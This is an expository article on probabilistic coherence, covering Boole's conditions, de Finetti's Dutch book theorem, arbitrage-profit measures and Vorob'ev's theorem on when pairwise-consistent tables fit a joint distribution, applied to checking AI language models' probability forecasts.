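# Local consistency checks and global coherence in AI probability judgments

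## When a set of probabilities is coherent

A set of probabilities is coherent when one consistent assignment of chances to all the possibilities could produce every number in it. George Boole worked out conditions of this sort in the 1850s and 1860s for statistics gathered on a single population. In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when nobody can bet against it and be certain to win. Researchers now apply the same standard to AI language models, which people increasingly ask for forecasts. In most of their tests, they compare only a few related answers at a time, so they can miss contradictions that appear only when all the answers are considered together.

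The usual way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for one in words. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) told each model that it was a probabilistic forecaster, showed it sixty days of a stock's returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. The model had to reply in a machine-readable format with one number between 0 and 1, to four decimal places. They asked each question in a fresh session, so the model had no access to its other answers. The wording, session, format and number of repeated samples together make up the elicitation, and a different elicitation can produce a different number from the same model.

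Forecasters are usually graded by comparing their forecasts with what happens. This is slow and takes many questions, since a single forecast of 30% is neither right nor wrong when the event happens. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single trading days two, five and ten years after dates in late 2025, and nobody can grade those answers before 2027. But anyone can check today whether the answers are consistent with each other. A model that gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance of no rain has made a mistake whether or not it rains. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) argues for this as a general way to evaluate models, because it requires only the model's answers and the known logical relations between the questions, with no record of outcomes and no human ratings. Andrews also advises keeping the model in one role for the whole batch of questions, since it isn't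 clear that a model's probabilities should agree across different personas.

### Ten candidates at 9% each

Suppose ten candidates stand for an office and exactly one will win. A forecaster gives each candidate a 9% chance. Any nine of these probabilities are coherent on their own, because they add up to 81% and the remaining 19% could belong to the tenth candidate. But all ten add up to 90%, when they should add up to 100% because one candidate is certain to win.

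A bettor can profit from the missing 10%. If each probability is treated as a price, a bet on one candidate costs 0.09 and pays 1 if that candidate wins. Buying all ten bets costs 0.90, and exactly one of them pays, so the bettor gains 0.10 whoever wins. A set of bets that guarantees a loss for the person who stated the probabilities is called a Dutch book.

An event here is anything that will either happen or not, and each question asks whether an event will happen. A joint distribution for a set of questions assigns a probability to every possible combination of yes-or-no answers, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the election, only ten combinations are possible because exactly one candidate gets a yes. Stated probabilities are coherent if there is a single joint distribution in which, for every question, the probabilities of the combinations with a yes to that question add up to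 its stated probability. A small test of size k checks whether the probabilities stated for some k questions are coherent by themselves. A whole-set test checks all the stated probabilities together. The ten forecasts pass every small test up to size nine but fail the whole-set test.

Probabilities that are too high are easier to detect than probabilities that are too low. At 12% each, nine candidates add up to 108%, so a test of size nine detects the error. At 9%, 2% or even 0% each, no test that leaves out a candidate can detect the error, because the missing probability could belong to the omitted candidate.

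### Boole's conditions of possible experience

The candidates exclude one another, which makes the arithmetic easy. Most sets of questions have looser links. Take two events A and B, and write P(AB) for the probability that both happen. There are four combinations of answers, and the three numbers P(A), P(B) and P(AB) fix the probability of each: P(AB) for both, P(A) − P(AB) for A alone, P(B) − P(AB) for B alone, and 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(AB) for neither. These four always add up to 1, so the only remaining demand is that none of them be negative. Rearranged, that demand reads

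$$\max(0,\; P(A)+P(B)-1)\;\le\; P(AB)\;\le\; \min(P(A),\,P(B)).$$

These are the Fréchet bounds, named after Maurice Fréchet, who wrote them out in the 1930s. For two events, the three numbers are coherent if and only if they satisfy these bounds. Augustus De Morgan had already used the lower bound for arguments such as "most men in a company have coats, most have waistcoats, so some have both". The textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* lists De Morgan's *Formal Logic* (1847) and Boole's *Laws of Thought* (1854) as the classical works on the subject.

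With three events, bounds on pairs are no longer enough. *On the Theory of Probabilities* (Boole, 1862) works through a case where the only data are the probability p that x and y occur together, the probability q that y and z do, and the probability r that z and x do. The problem is to find which values of p, q and r could have come from actual observation.

Boole's method was to split the events into their ultimate alternatives, give each alternative an unknown probability, write the data as sums of the unknowns, and then eliminate the unknowns. Let λ be the probability that all three events happen. Then x and y happen without z with probability p − λ, and the other two pairs happen without the third event with probabilities q − λ and r − λ. The four alternatives exclude one another, so their total, p + q + r − 2λ, is at most 1. That makes λ at least (p + q + r − 1)/2. But λ is also at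 most p, since three events can't happen together more often than two of them do. Putting the two limits on λ side by side leaves a condition on the data alone,

$$p \;\ge\; q + r - 1,$$

and two more like it with the letters exchanged. Boole called the results "conditions of possible experience". Data that break them cannot have come from observing one population.

The 1862 paper gives a medical example. In records of a disease, symptoms x and y occur together in two-fifths of cases, y and z in two-thirds, and z and x in four-fifths, which is 6, 10 and 12 patients out of every 15. If 10 patients have y and z, and 12 have z and x, then at least 7 must belong to both groups and so have all three symptoms. That means at least 7 have x and y together, but the records show only 6. The three figures therefore can't all be true of the same patients, although any two of them could be.

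Boole's 1854 book had used a rougher method, which he knew did not always find the tightest limits. In a footnote, he regretted the loss of a manuscript on the general problem, which he treated as a search for the best numerical coefficients subject to one linear inequality for each combination of events. This is more or less a linear program, a term that appeared about ninety years later.

### Three events that fit pair by pair

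The same thing happens when a forecaster states single probabilities as well as joint ones. Suppose the forecaster gives A, B and C a probability of 0.5 each, and gives each pair a probability of 0.1 that both happen. For A and B, the four combinations then have probabilities of 0.1 for both, 0.4 for A without B, 0.4 for B without A and 0.1 for neither. None is negative and they sum to 1, so the pair passes. The other two pairs pass by symmetry.

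All three events together break another of Boole's inequalities:

$$P(A)+P(B)+P(C)-P(AB)-P(BC)-P(AC)\;\le\; 1.$$

The inequality follows from counting the events that happen and subtracting the number of pairs that happen together. The result is 0 if no event happens, 1 if one happens, 1 if two happen (two events minus one pair), and 0 if all three happen (three events minus three pairs). Since the result never exceeds 1, its average under any joint distribution can't either. That average is the left-hand side of the inequality. The stated numbers give 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, which exceeds 1.

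The count also equals 1 except when none or all of the events happen, so the left-hand side equals 1 minus the probability of "none" minus the probability of "all three". The left-hand side could be 1.2 only if those two probabilities added up to −0.2. *Extended Boole-Bell inequalities applicable to quantum theory* (2009) derives inequalities of this family in much the same way, from the fact that the eight products for the eight combinations of three yes-or-no variables always add up to 1. Replacing an event with its opposite gives further inequalities.

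Each probability in the inequality corresponds to one bet in the Dutch book. The bettor sells one bet on each of A, B and C at 0.5, taking in 1.50, and buys one bet on each pair at 0.1, paying 0.30. This leaves the bettor with 1.20 before the bets are settled.

| Events that happen | In hand | Paid out on A, B, C | Collected on pairs | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| One | 1.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
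| Two | 1.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.20 |
| All three | 1.20 | 3 | 3 | 1.20 |

The bettor gains at least 0.20 in every case. The six bets have a stake of 1 each, so the sure gain per unit staked is 0.20/6, or 1/30. The gain has to be divided in some such way because doubling every stake doubles it. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents can do Bayesian inference, treats Dutch books as a yes-or-no diagnostic because any payoff above zero can be increased without limit by raising the stakes.

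Counting the conjunctions as separate questions, the forecaster has answered six questions, and any five of the answers are coherent. For example, the other five answers are consistent with a P(A) of 0.3, and the five that remain without P(AB) are consistent with a P(AB) of 0.3. As in the election example, only a check of the whole set finds the incoherence, but here the events do not form a partition.

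*Spooky Action at No Distance* (2016) points out that none of Boole's conditions can fail when all the frequencies come from one sample. If the same hundred patients supply every figure, the figures are coherent because the proportions of patients with each combination of attributes form a joint distribution. A failure therefore means that the figures came from different samples or that a question changed its meaning between measurements. *Possible Experience* (2009) emphasizes the second explanation. It objects to Boole's phrase because the measured results were obviously possible, and it suggests that the mistake may lie in matching them to one fixed set of logical variables. Either explanation could apply to a language model that answers every question in a fresh session. Both also explain why physicists are interested in Boole, since Bell's inequality in quantum mechanics is one of his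 conditions for a larger ring of questions. Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues tested it on chatbots in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language* (2025).

### De Finetti's theorem

In both examples, the incoherent probabilities gave someone a way to make money. De Finetti proved that incoherent probabilities always do. He began with a problem in using bets to measure belief, which he described in a 1931 paper translated in part by Maggis (2023) in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*. A person's terms for a single bet may reflect love or fear of risk more than confidence in the event. So de Finetti imagined a bookmaker who has to quote a price for every event on a list and accept any bet at that price, in either direction. Such a bookmaker can't adjust a price to favor one side without inviting bets on the other. De Finetti called the bookmaker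 coherent if no opponent can be sure of winning, and described the calculus of probability as "the mathematical theory that teaches us to be coherent". Frank Ramsey independently reached a similar argument at almost the same time. De Finetti published his best-known statement of the theory in 1937.

Suppose there are finitely many events, E₁ to Eₙ, and let ω₁ to ωₘ be the possible worlds, meaning the combinations of answers that logic allows. The grid M has a row for each event and a column for each world, with a 1 where the event happens in that world and a 0 where it doesn't. A joint distribution is a list π of m nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and it gives the events probabilities Mπ. The stated probabilities p are coherent if p = Mπ for some such π. A bet with stake bᵢ on event Eᵢ gains bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) in world ωⱼ, where a negative stake means selling the bet.

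**Theorem.** The stated probabilities are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

If p = Mπ, no Dutch book exists. The average gain of any set of bets under π is the sum of bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ). Every term is zero, so the average gain is zero, and the gain can't be positive in every world.

The other direction, that a Dutch book exists whenever p is incoherent, is easiest to see geometrically. Each column of M is the list of 0s and 1s that a forecaster would state after learning which world is real. The coherent lists are the weighted averages of these columns. They form the coherent polytope, a solid region with flat faces and the columns as its corners. An incoherent p is a point outside this polytope.

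Let c be the point of the polytope nearest to p in ordinary distance, and let the stakes be b = c − p, the arrow from p to c. Take any corner v. The arrow from c to v can't point back towards p even slightly, because then a short step from c towards v would stay inside the polytope and come closer to p, and c was the nearest point. In symbols, b·(v − c) ≥ 0. The bettor's gain in the world belonging to v is

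$$b\cdot(v-p)\;=\;b\cdot(v-c)+b\cdot(c-p)\;\ge\; |b|^2\;>\;0.$$

This holds for every corner, so the bets win in every world, which completes the proof. Following the arrow, the bettor buys bets on events whose probability is higher in the nearest coherent list than in the forecaster's, and sells bets on those whose probability is lower. In the three-event example, the nearest coherent list lowers each single probability by 1/30 and raises each pair's by 1/30, so the bettor sells the singles and buys the pairs in equal amounts, as in the table.

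The polytope shows which conditions a pairwise check leaves out. For two events and their conjunction, it is a tetrahedron. Its four corners correspond to the four combinations of truth values, and its four faces correspond to the conditions behind the Fréchet bounds. For three events and their three pairwise conjunctions, the polytope has eight corners in six dimensions and sixteen faces. Twelve faces correspond to the Fréchet conditions for the three pairs. The other four correspond to conditions that involve all three events, which are the inequality above and three of the form P(A) ≥ P(AB) + P(AC) − P(BC). The stated numbers satisfy fifteen of the sixteen conditions.

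Maggis proves the theorem with a more elementary argument in a different setting, where the bookmaker prices every event that can be built from the basic ones with "and", "or" and "not". If the prices are incoherent, then some price is negative, or the certain event has a price other than 1, or two events that exclude each other have prices that don't add up to the price of "one or the other". The Dutch book in the last case takes three bets. If A and B exclude each other and "A or B" is priced above the sum of their prices, the bettor buys A, buys B and sells "A or B". The payoffs cancel in every world, and the bettor keeps the price difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in discussing the additivity rule, also notes that the agent considers each bet in such a package fair and that the loss appears only when someone combines them.

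Tests of size three are enough to guarantee coherence if a forecaster gives a probability for every event. They miss the incoherence in the two examples because each forecaster gives only some of the probabilities. The ten-candidate forecaster states ten, but the ten candidates generate 1,024 events (every possible group of candidates, from none to all). If the forecaster stated the rest, some three of the 1,024 probabilities would have to be inconsistent with each other. Nobody asked for the rest, and larger sets of questions generate too many events to ask about them all.

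### The largest sure gain

The theorem sorts lists of probabilities into coherent and incoherent. To say how incoherent a list is, Andrews and Sarkar allow the bettor one unit of stake in total, spread over the events in any way, and look for the largest gain that the bettor can guarantee:

$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i|\le 1}\;\;\min_{j}\;\;\sum_i b_i\,(M_{ij}-p_i).$$

They call this number the arbitrage profit. The term comes from finance, where it means riskless profit from inconsistent prices. The idea itself passed from probability to finance, and Maggis traces the modern theory of asset pricing by arbitrage, developed in the 1970s, back to de Finetti's bookmaker.

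One can find the arbitrage profit with a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. The unknowns are the stakes and a number t. The program maximizes t, with one inequality for each possible world requiring the bets to gain at least t there. Splitting each stake into an amount bought and an amount sold, neither negative, removes the absolute values. The maximum is zero when the list is coherent and positive otherwise. Logicians have studied the yes-or-no version as probabilistic satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some distribution over possible worlds gives a set of logical formulas their assigned probabilities. *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) identifies the coherent assignments with the satisfiable cases. The program can grow quickly because the number of worlds can double with every added question.

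The arbitrage profit has a second meaning that involves no betting. It equals the largest single correction needed to reach the nearest coherent list, when "nearest" means keeping that largest correction as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\;\max_i\;\;\bigl|(M\pi)_i-p_i\bigr|.$$

One direction of this equality is easy to prove. For any permitted bets and any joint distribution π, the guaranteed gain is at most the average gain under π, which is at most the largest gap between (Mπ)ᵢ and pᵢ because the stakes total at most 1. So the guaranteed gain from any set of permitted bets is a lower bound on the arbitrage profit, and the largest gap for any joint distribution is an upper bound.

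Andrews and Sarkar prove that the best floor equals the lowest ceiling. They first let the opponent choose a distribution π over worlds instead of a single worst world. This doesn't change the bettor's guaranteed gain, because an average is never below its smallest term. The expected gain is now linear in the stakes for a fixed distribution and linear in the distribution for fixed stakes. By the minimax theorem for such games, the order in which the two sides choose therefore doesn't affect the result. If the opponent chooses π first, the bettor does best by putting the whole unit on the event with the widest gap, for an expected gain equal to that gap. The opponent therefore picks the π whose widest gap is smallest.

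The examples can be settled by hand with floors and ceilings. For the three events, the six equal bets give a floor of 1/30. A ceiling comes from assigning probability 0.2 to each world where exactly one event happens and 2/15 to each world where exactly two happen. These weights add up to 1 and make each single probability 7/15, which is 1/30 below 0.5, and each pair 2/15, which is 1/30 above 0.1. The floor and ceiling are equal, so no better bet exists. For the ten candidates, spreading the unit evenly over ten bets guarantees 0.01, and moving every forecast from 9% to 10% is a correction of 0.01. For Boole's medical figures the value is 1/45, which the bettor guarantees by buying xy and selling the other two pairs.

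The ten forecasts leave out a tenth of the total probability, but they score only 0.01 because of the rule on stakes. Under that rule, the arbitrage profit equals the size of the largest correction, and an error spread over many questions needs only a small correction to each. Another rule limits each bet to 1 separately and does not cap the total. The sure gains are then 0.10 for the candidates and 0.20 for the three events, and each equals the smallest possible sum of all the corrections. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) attributes the general form of that equality to a 2015 paper by Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger. They had already connected Dutch books with measures of inconsistency in logic in a 2014 report, *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*. Neither rule is the right one in general, but a figure for incoherence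 means little unless the reader knows which rule produced it.

The arbitrage profit also depends on which questions are asked. Adding an event can raise the profit but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new event. For the candidates, the profit stays at zero through nine questions and becomes positive at the tenth. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews correctly stresses that the theorem is an "if and only if", so once a list of answers passes the whole-set test, no further test of the same answers can show that the model is incoherent. However, the answer to one more question can always make the list incoherent.

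### Coherent forecasts can be badly wrong

Under the theorem, whether probabilities are coherent does not depend on what actually happens. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is coherent on any set of events because all the probability is on one possible world. No bettor can be sure of winning against the forecaster, whose prediction could conceivably be right. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) gives the same caution about a related result for forecasts that change over time. A sure loss shows that the valuations disagree with one another, but not that any of them is inaccurate.

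A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. In the ten-candidate race, the incoherent forecaster who puts 9% on each candidate scores 0.0901, whoever wins. A coherent forecaster who puts 100% on a candidate who then loses scores 0.2, more than twice as bad. If the race really is wide open, the incoherent forecast is a much better guide to it, even though betting on it loses money for certain. Putting 10% on each candidate is coherent and slightly more accurate still, scoring 0.0900 whoever wins.

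## Vorob'ev's theorem on when agreeing parts fit into a whole

Checking small groups of questions is sometimes enough to show that all the probabilities are coherent. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities for rain on Monday and Tuesday together, and for rain on Tuesday and Wednesday together. If both sets imply the same chance of rain on Tuesday, some joint distribution for the three days produces them all. If the forecaster also gives probabilities for Monday and Wednesday together, agreement on each day's chance of rain no longer guarantees that such a distribution exists. Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, determined exactly which arrangements of questions have this guarantee.

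### The marginal problem

A table gives the probability of every combination of answers to one small group of questions. It has four entries for two yes-or-no questions and eight for three. The marginal problem is to decide whether tables for overlapping groups all come from one joint distribution. If the groups don't overlap, the answer is always yes, because multiplying the tables together gives such a distribution.

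Jha and Nechita (2024), in *On random classical marginal problems with applications to quantum information theory*, trace the marginal problem back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1940 and to Fréchet in 1951. Nikolai Vorob'ev, a mathematician in Leningrad, came to it in the late 1950s while developing a theory of coalitional games, which Vorobjov (2007), in *What is . . . a coalitional game?*, classes as "forgotten game theory". A player in such a game can belong to several coalitions. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Coalitional game*, one can think of each coalition's members as meeting in a conference to choose a coordinated strategy. If the coalitions choose at random, each has a table of probabilities for its members' joint choices. A player who belongs to two coalitions must have the same probabilities in both. Determining whether a single lottery over everybody's choices could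 produce all the tables is then a marginal problem.

Two tables have overlap agreement when they assign the same probability to every combination of answers to the questions they share.

Tables that come from one joint distribution always agree. The chance of rain on Tuesday is the total probability of all the combinations with rain on Tuesday. Adding up the rainy-Tuesday entries in either the Monday–Tuesday table or the Tuesday–Wednesday table gives this same total, because each entry is already a sum over some of those combinations. *Relational Databases and Bell's Theorem* (Abramsky, 2013) gives a one-line version of this argument for databases.

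But agreeing tables need not come from a joint distribution. In an example from Jha and Nechita, there are three yes-or-no questions and a table for each pair. In every table, the two answers always differ, and yes-no is as likely as no-yes. Each question therefore has a 0.5 probability of a yes in both of its tables, so the tables agree. But no joint distribution can produce all three tables, because three yes-or-no answers can't all differ from one another.

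### Acyclic arrangements

**Theorem.** Overlap agreement guarantees a joint distribution, for every choice of tables, if and only if the groups of questions are acyclic.

The condition depends only on how the groups are arranged. As Barbosa (2014) points out in *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages*, the probabilities don't matter, and neither does the number of possible answers to a question, as long as there are at least two. Many sets of tables in a cyclic arrangement are coherent, such as those of a forecaster who treats all the events as independent, but agreement on the overlaps isn't enough to prove that they are coherent.

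When every group is a pair, "acyclic" has its usual meaning for networks. Draw a dot for each question and a line for each pair, and the arrangement is acyclic if the lines never form a closed loop. Larger groups need a more careful definition. The easiest one to use is a procedure that the database researcher Marc Graham described in 1979, which repeats two steps for as long as either applies:

1. Delete any question that appears in only one group.
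2. Delete any group that lies entirely inside another group.

The arrangement is acyclic if nothing is left at the end. The order of the steps doesn't affect the result.

Budroni, Miklin and Chaves (2016), in *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals*, run the procedure on six questions, A to F. Suppose the groups are ABC, BDE and CEF. A, D and F each appear in only one group, so step 1 deletes them and leaves BC, BE and CE. Each remaining question is in two groups, and no group lies inside another, so the procedure stops. The arrangement is cyclic, and the remaining pairs form a triangle like the one in the always-different example.

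If we add a fourth group, BCE, deleting A, D and F leaves BC, BE, CE and BCE. The three pairs all lie inside BCE, so step 2 deletes them. B, C and E then appear in only one group, so step 1 deletes them too. Nothing is left, so the arrangement is acyclic.

The extra table helps because it makes overlap agreement much stricter, though it also gives the forecaster one more chance to be inconsistent. Before, the tables had to agree only about B, C and E individually. Now the probabilities for BC, BE and CE must all match a single table for the three questions, which rules out the triangle's contradiction.

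Vorob'ev used a different definition, which he called regularity, but it also works by removing questions that belong to only one group. Other writers had assumed that the two definitions are equivalent. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) could not find a published proof, so they gave one in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*.

### Gluing tables together

To prove that agreement is enough in an acyclic arrangement, start with two tables. Let one cover x and y and the other y and z, where each letter can stand for several questions. If the tables give the same probabilities P(y), define

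$$Q(x,y,z)=\frac{P(x,y)\,P(y,z)}{P(y)},$$

with Q equal to 0 wherever P(y) is 0. This amounts to drawing x and y from one table, and then drawing z from the other table using only the rows that match y.

Summing Q over all values of z turns P(y, z) into P(y), which cancels and leaves P(x, y). Summing over x leaves P(y, z) in the same way. So Q is a joint distribution that reproduces both tables. The proof uses overlap agreement here because both cancellations need the same P(y).

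Suppose, for instance, that the forecaster's tables for the three days are these.

| | Both days | Earlier day only | Later day only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday and Tuesday | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Tuesday and Wednesday | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both give Tuesday a 50% chance of rain. In the glued distribution, the probability of rain on all three days is 0.3 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.24, and the probability of rain on Monday and Tuesday only is 0.3 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.06. These add up to 0.3, the original probability of rain on both Monday and Tuesday.

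Larger acyclic arrangements need repeated gluing. Put the groups back in the reverse of the order in which Graham's procedure deleted them. Each returning group then shares questions with the groups already in place only through a single one of them. The distribution built so far reproduces that one group's table, which agrees with the returning table by assumption. So the returning table also agrees with the distribution, and the formula can glue them together. For the six questions, start from BCE and glue on ABC, BDE and CEF:

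$$\frac{P(B,C,E)\,P(A,B,C)\,P(B,D,E)\,P(C,E,F)}{P(B,C)\,P(B,E)\,P(C,E)}.$$

This is essentially Vorob'ev's own proof. Xu and Cabello (2018) give a version that adds one question at a time in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility*. They credit Hans Kellerer with independent proofs and describe the theorem as the basis of a fundamental result on expert systems. Kellerer worked more generally on distributions with given marginals, and Strassen derived one of his results under somewhat stronger assumptions in *The Existence of Probability Measures with Given Marginals*. Vorob'ev extended the theorem from probabilities to random transitions, again for use in game theory, in *On Families of Random Transitions* (Vorob'yev, 1964).

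The glued distribution is usually only one of many that fit. In the weather example, it gives a probability of 0.26 to rain on both Monday and Wednesday, but other joint distributions with the same two tables give anything from 0.2 to 0.4. Atserias and Kolaitis show that gluing two tables gives the fitting distribution with the greatest entropy, the one that adds the least information to what the tables contain. The forecaster hasn't committed to that distribution, and the proof uses it only to show that at least one fits.

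The argument fails if we add a third table for Monday and Wednesday. Both of its days appear in the earlier tables, but neither earlier table contains both. Suppose the forecaster gives rain on both Monday and Wednesday a probability of 0.1. With probabilities of 0.4 for Monday and 0.5 for Wednesday, this table is valid and agrees with the other two. But Tuesday's 0.5 probability of rain includes 0.3 with rain on Monday and 0.4 with rain on Wednesday. As in Boole's medical example, these two parts must overlap, here by at least 0.2, so the probability of rain on both Monday and Wednesday can't be as low as 0.1.

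Gluing can also fail in a cyclic arrangement even when a joint distribution exists. Atserias and Kolaitis give three tables of counts from the same twelve cases, one for each pair of three columns. They glue the tables in two orders, and neither result reproduces all three tables. So a tester can't treat failed gluing as evidence of incoherence.

### Rings and hollow simplices

The other half of the theorem requires a counterexample for every cyclic arrangement. Every cyclic arrangement can be reduced to one of two simple shapes by deleting some of the questions and then dropping any groups that lie inside others. One shape is a ring, which has at least four questions in a circle and a group for each pair of neighbors. The other is a hollow simplex, which has at least three questions and, for each question, a group containing all the others. With four questions, these groups are like the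 faces of a hollow tetrahedron. A counterexample for either shape also works for the full arrangement if each deleted question is given one answer with probability 1.

Atserias and Kolaitis use remainders to construct both counterexamples. For a ring, 1 stands for yes and 0 for no. One pair of neighbors is certain to have different answers, and every other pair is certain to have the same answer. The two possible combinations in each pair have a probability of 0.5 each. Every question then has a 0.5 probability of yes in both of its tables, so the tables agree.

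For any pattern of answers around the ring, adding up the two answers in every pair gives an even total, because each answer is counted twice. But the tables require an odd total, because the one pair with different answers adds up to 1 and every other pair adds up to 0 or 2. So no pattern of answers is possible under all the tables, and no joint distribution can match them. Bell's inequality is a condition on a ring of four questions.

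In a hollow simplex with n questions, each question belongs to n − 1 groups, so the argument uses remainders after division by n − 1. With four questions, the possible answers are 0, 1 and 2. The three answers in a group must add up to a multiple of 3 in three of the groups, and to one more than a multiple of 3 in the fourth. Each group allows nine combinations, each with probability 1/9. Any two answers in a group determine the third, so every pair of answers also has probability 1/9 and the tables agree. But adding up all four groups counts every answer three times, which makes the total a multiple of 3, while the tables require a remainder of 1.

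The idea comes from Grigori Tseitin, who used a similar construction in logic in 1968. He built large sets of logical statements in which any fixed number of statements can be true together, but not all of them. Vorob'ev treated rings in much the same way as Atserias and Kolaitis, but he needed a longer calculation in linear algebra for hollow simplices.

The two shapes can be hard to spot inside larger groups. Barbosa describes six questions in three opposite pairs, with a group for every choice of one question from each pair. The eight resulting groups of three are arranged like the faces of a hollow octahedron, and deleting one opposite pair leaves a ring of four. Kharoof and Okay (2026), in *Possibilistic collapse and extremality of simplicial distributions*, give agreeing yes-or-no tables for this arrangement. The number of yes answers is certain to be even in seven groups and odd in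 the eighth, so the total over all the groups would be odd. But each question belongs to four groups, so the total has to be even, and again no pattern of answers is possible.

### Four yes-or-no questions

For a hollow simplex with four questions, the remainder argument requires three possible answers per question. Most forecasting questions have only two, but counterexamples exist for two-answer questions as well.

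For yes-or-no questions A, B, C and D, let 1110 stand for yes to A, B and C and no to D. The patterns 0000 and 1110 each get a weight of −1/6. Each pattern that differs from one of these in a single answer gets +1/6. Those are 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001, which differ from 0000, and 0110, 1010, 1100 and 1111, which differ from 1110. The other six patterns get zero. The weights add up to 1, but they aren't a joint distribution because two of them are negative.

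Adding the weights of each pair of patterns that differ only in one question gives the table for the other three. Each negative weight is always paired with a positive weight of the same size, so the two sum to zero and the results are ordinary tables. The tables for A, B and D, for B, C and D, and for A, C and D are identical when the answers are listed in the alphabetical order of the questions.

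| Answers | A, B and C | D and any two of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 010 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| 001 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 110 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 101 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 011 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1/6 |

The four tables agree wherever they overlap, since they come from the same sixteen weights. Each table is a joint distribution for its own three questions, so the forecaster passes every test of size three.

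But no joint distribution for all four questions fits these tables. The probability that A happens while C and D don't is 1/3. If B doesn't happen either, then none of B, C and D happens, which has a probability of 0. If B does happen, then A and B happen without D, which also has a probability of 0. A joint distribution would therefore have to give the original event a probability of both 1/3 and 0, which is impossible.

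The same three entries show that changing the weights can't help. Any weights w that produce the tables must satisfy

$$w(0000)+w(1000)=0,\quad w(1000)+w(1100)=\tfrac13,\quad w(1100)+w(1110)=0.$$

Subtracting the middle equation from the sum of the other two gives w(0000) + w(1110) = −1/3, so at least one of these two weights must be negative. The equations also describe a Dutch book. The bettor sells a bet on the event with probability 1/3 and gets free bets on the two events with probability 0. Whenever the bettor has to pay out, one of the free bets pays the same amount, so the bettor always keeps at least 1/3.

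Kharoof and Okay give easier-to-remember tables for the same arrangement. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, each with probability 1/3, and the fourth question is whether some law will pass. In the table for the law and candidates 1 and 2, the law passes exactly when one of those two wins. The tables for the other two pairs have the same form. If candidate 1 wins, the law must pass according to the table with candidates 1 and 2 but fail according to the table with candidates 2 and 3. The same contradiction arises whoever wins, even though the four tables agree. Their construction extends to any larger number of candidates.

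### No fixed test size is always enough

The negative-weight example extends to n yes-or-no questions. The pattern with no yes answers and the pattern with yes to only the first three questions each get weight −1/(2n − 2). Each of the 2n patterns one answer away from either gets +1/(2n − 2). The weights add up to (2n − 2)/(2n − 2) = 1. Leaving out any one question adds each negative weight to a positive one of equal size, so all the tables for n − 1 questions are non-negative and agree. The three equations are the same as before, except that 1/(n − 1) replaces 1/3, so the two negative weights must add up to −1/(n − 1).

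For any test size k, a forecaster's answers to k + 1 questions can therefore pass every test of size k but fail the whole-set test. With three questions, the construction gives the three pairs whose answers always differ.

The gap shrinks from 1/2 for three questions to 1/3 for four, 1/9 for ten and 1/99 for a hundred. Rounding to the nearest percentage point could easily create or hide a gap of 1/99 among three probabilities. So although no test size is large enough for every case, these examples don't show that large tests miss large errors.

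### The same condition in databases

In 1983 the computer scientists Catriel Beeri, Ronald Fagin, David Maier and Mihalis Yannakakis proved a version of the theorem for databases, apparently without knowing about Vorob'ev's work. A database might store one table of which suppliers provide which parts, another of which parts go into which projects, and a third of which suppliers work on which projects. Its designers may want to know whether all three could be extracts from one large table of suppliers, parts and projects, which database researchers call a universal relation. This is possible only if the columns that any two tables share contain the same combinations of entries in both. Beeri and colleagues showed that this agreement is enough for all possible contents of the tables exactly when the groups of columns are acyclic.

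A database table records which combinations occur, but not how often. Keeping only the combinations with probability above zero turns a probability table into a database table. If the resulting tables have no universal relation, the original probabilities have no joint distribution. The four-question example fails in this way, because each of the sixteen patterns contains a combination of three answers with probability zero.

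But probabilities can pass the database test and still be incoherent. In the earlier example, three events have probability 0.5 each, and each pair has probability 0.1 of occurring together. These probabilities are incoherent, but all four combinations are possible for every pair, so the relation containing all eight patterns is a universal relation.

Atserias and Kolaitis prove both versions of the theorem at once by attaching a weight to every record. The weights can be probabilities, counts or a mark for "present", and the same condition on the groups applies in each case. Abramsky had already shown that database researchers looking for a universal relation and physicists studying Bell's theorem were working on the same mathematical problem.

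### Choosing which questions to ask

A tester who can choose the questions can choose them so that passing the small checks guarantees coherence. For example, the tester could ask about rain on a hundred consecutive days, with a table for every two neighboring days. These pairs form a chain, which is acyclic, so the tester only has to compare the chances of rain for the 98 days that appear in two tables. If they all match, the 99 tables are coherent, and the tester doesn't need to examine the 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns of rain.

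The disadvantage is that a chain can't reveal the errors that small tests miss. If the neighboring tables agree, all the tables are coherent together, even if the forecaster would have given an absurd answer about Monday and Wednesday. To find such errors, a tester should ask questions that close a loop, and then test the whole loop. A result from one kind of test is weak evidence about the other, so the choice of questions matters.

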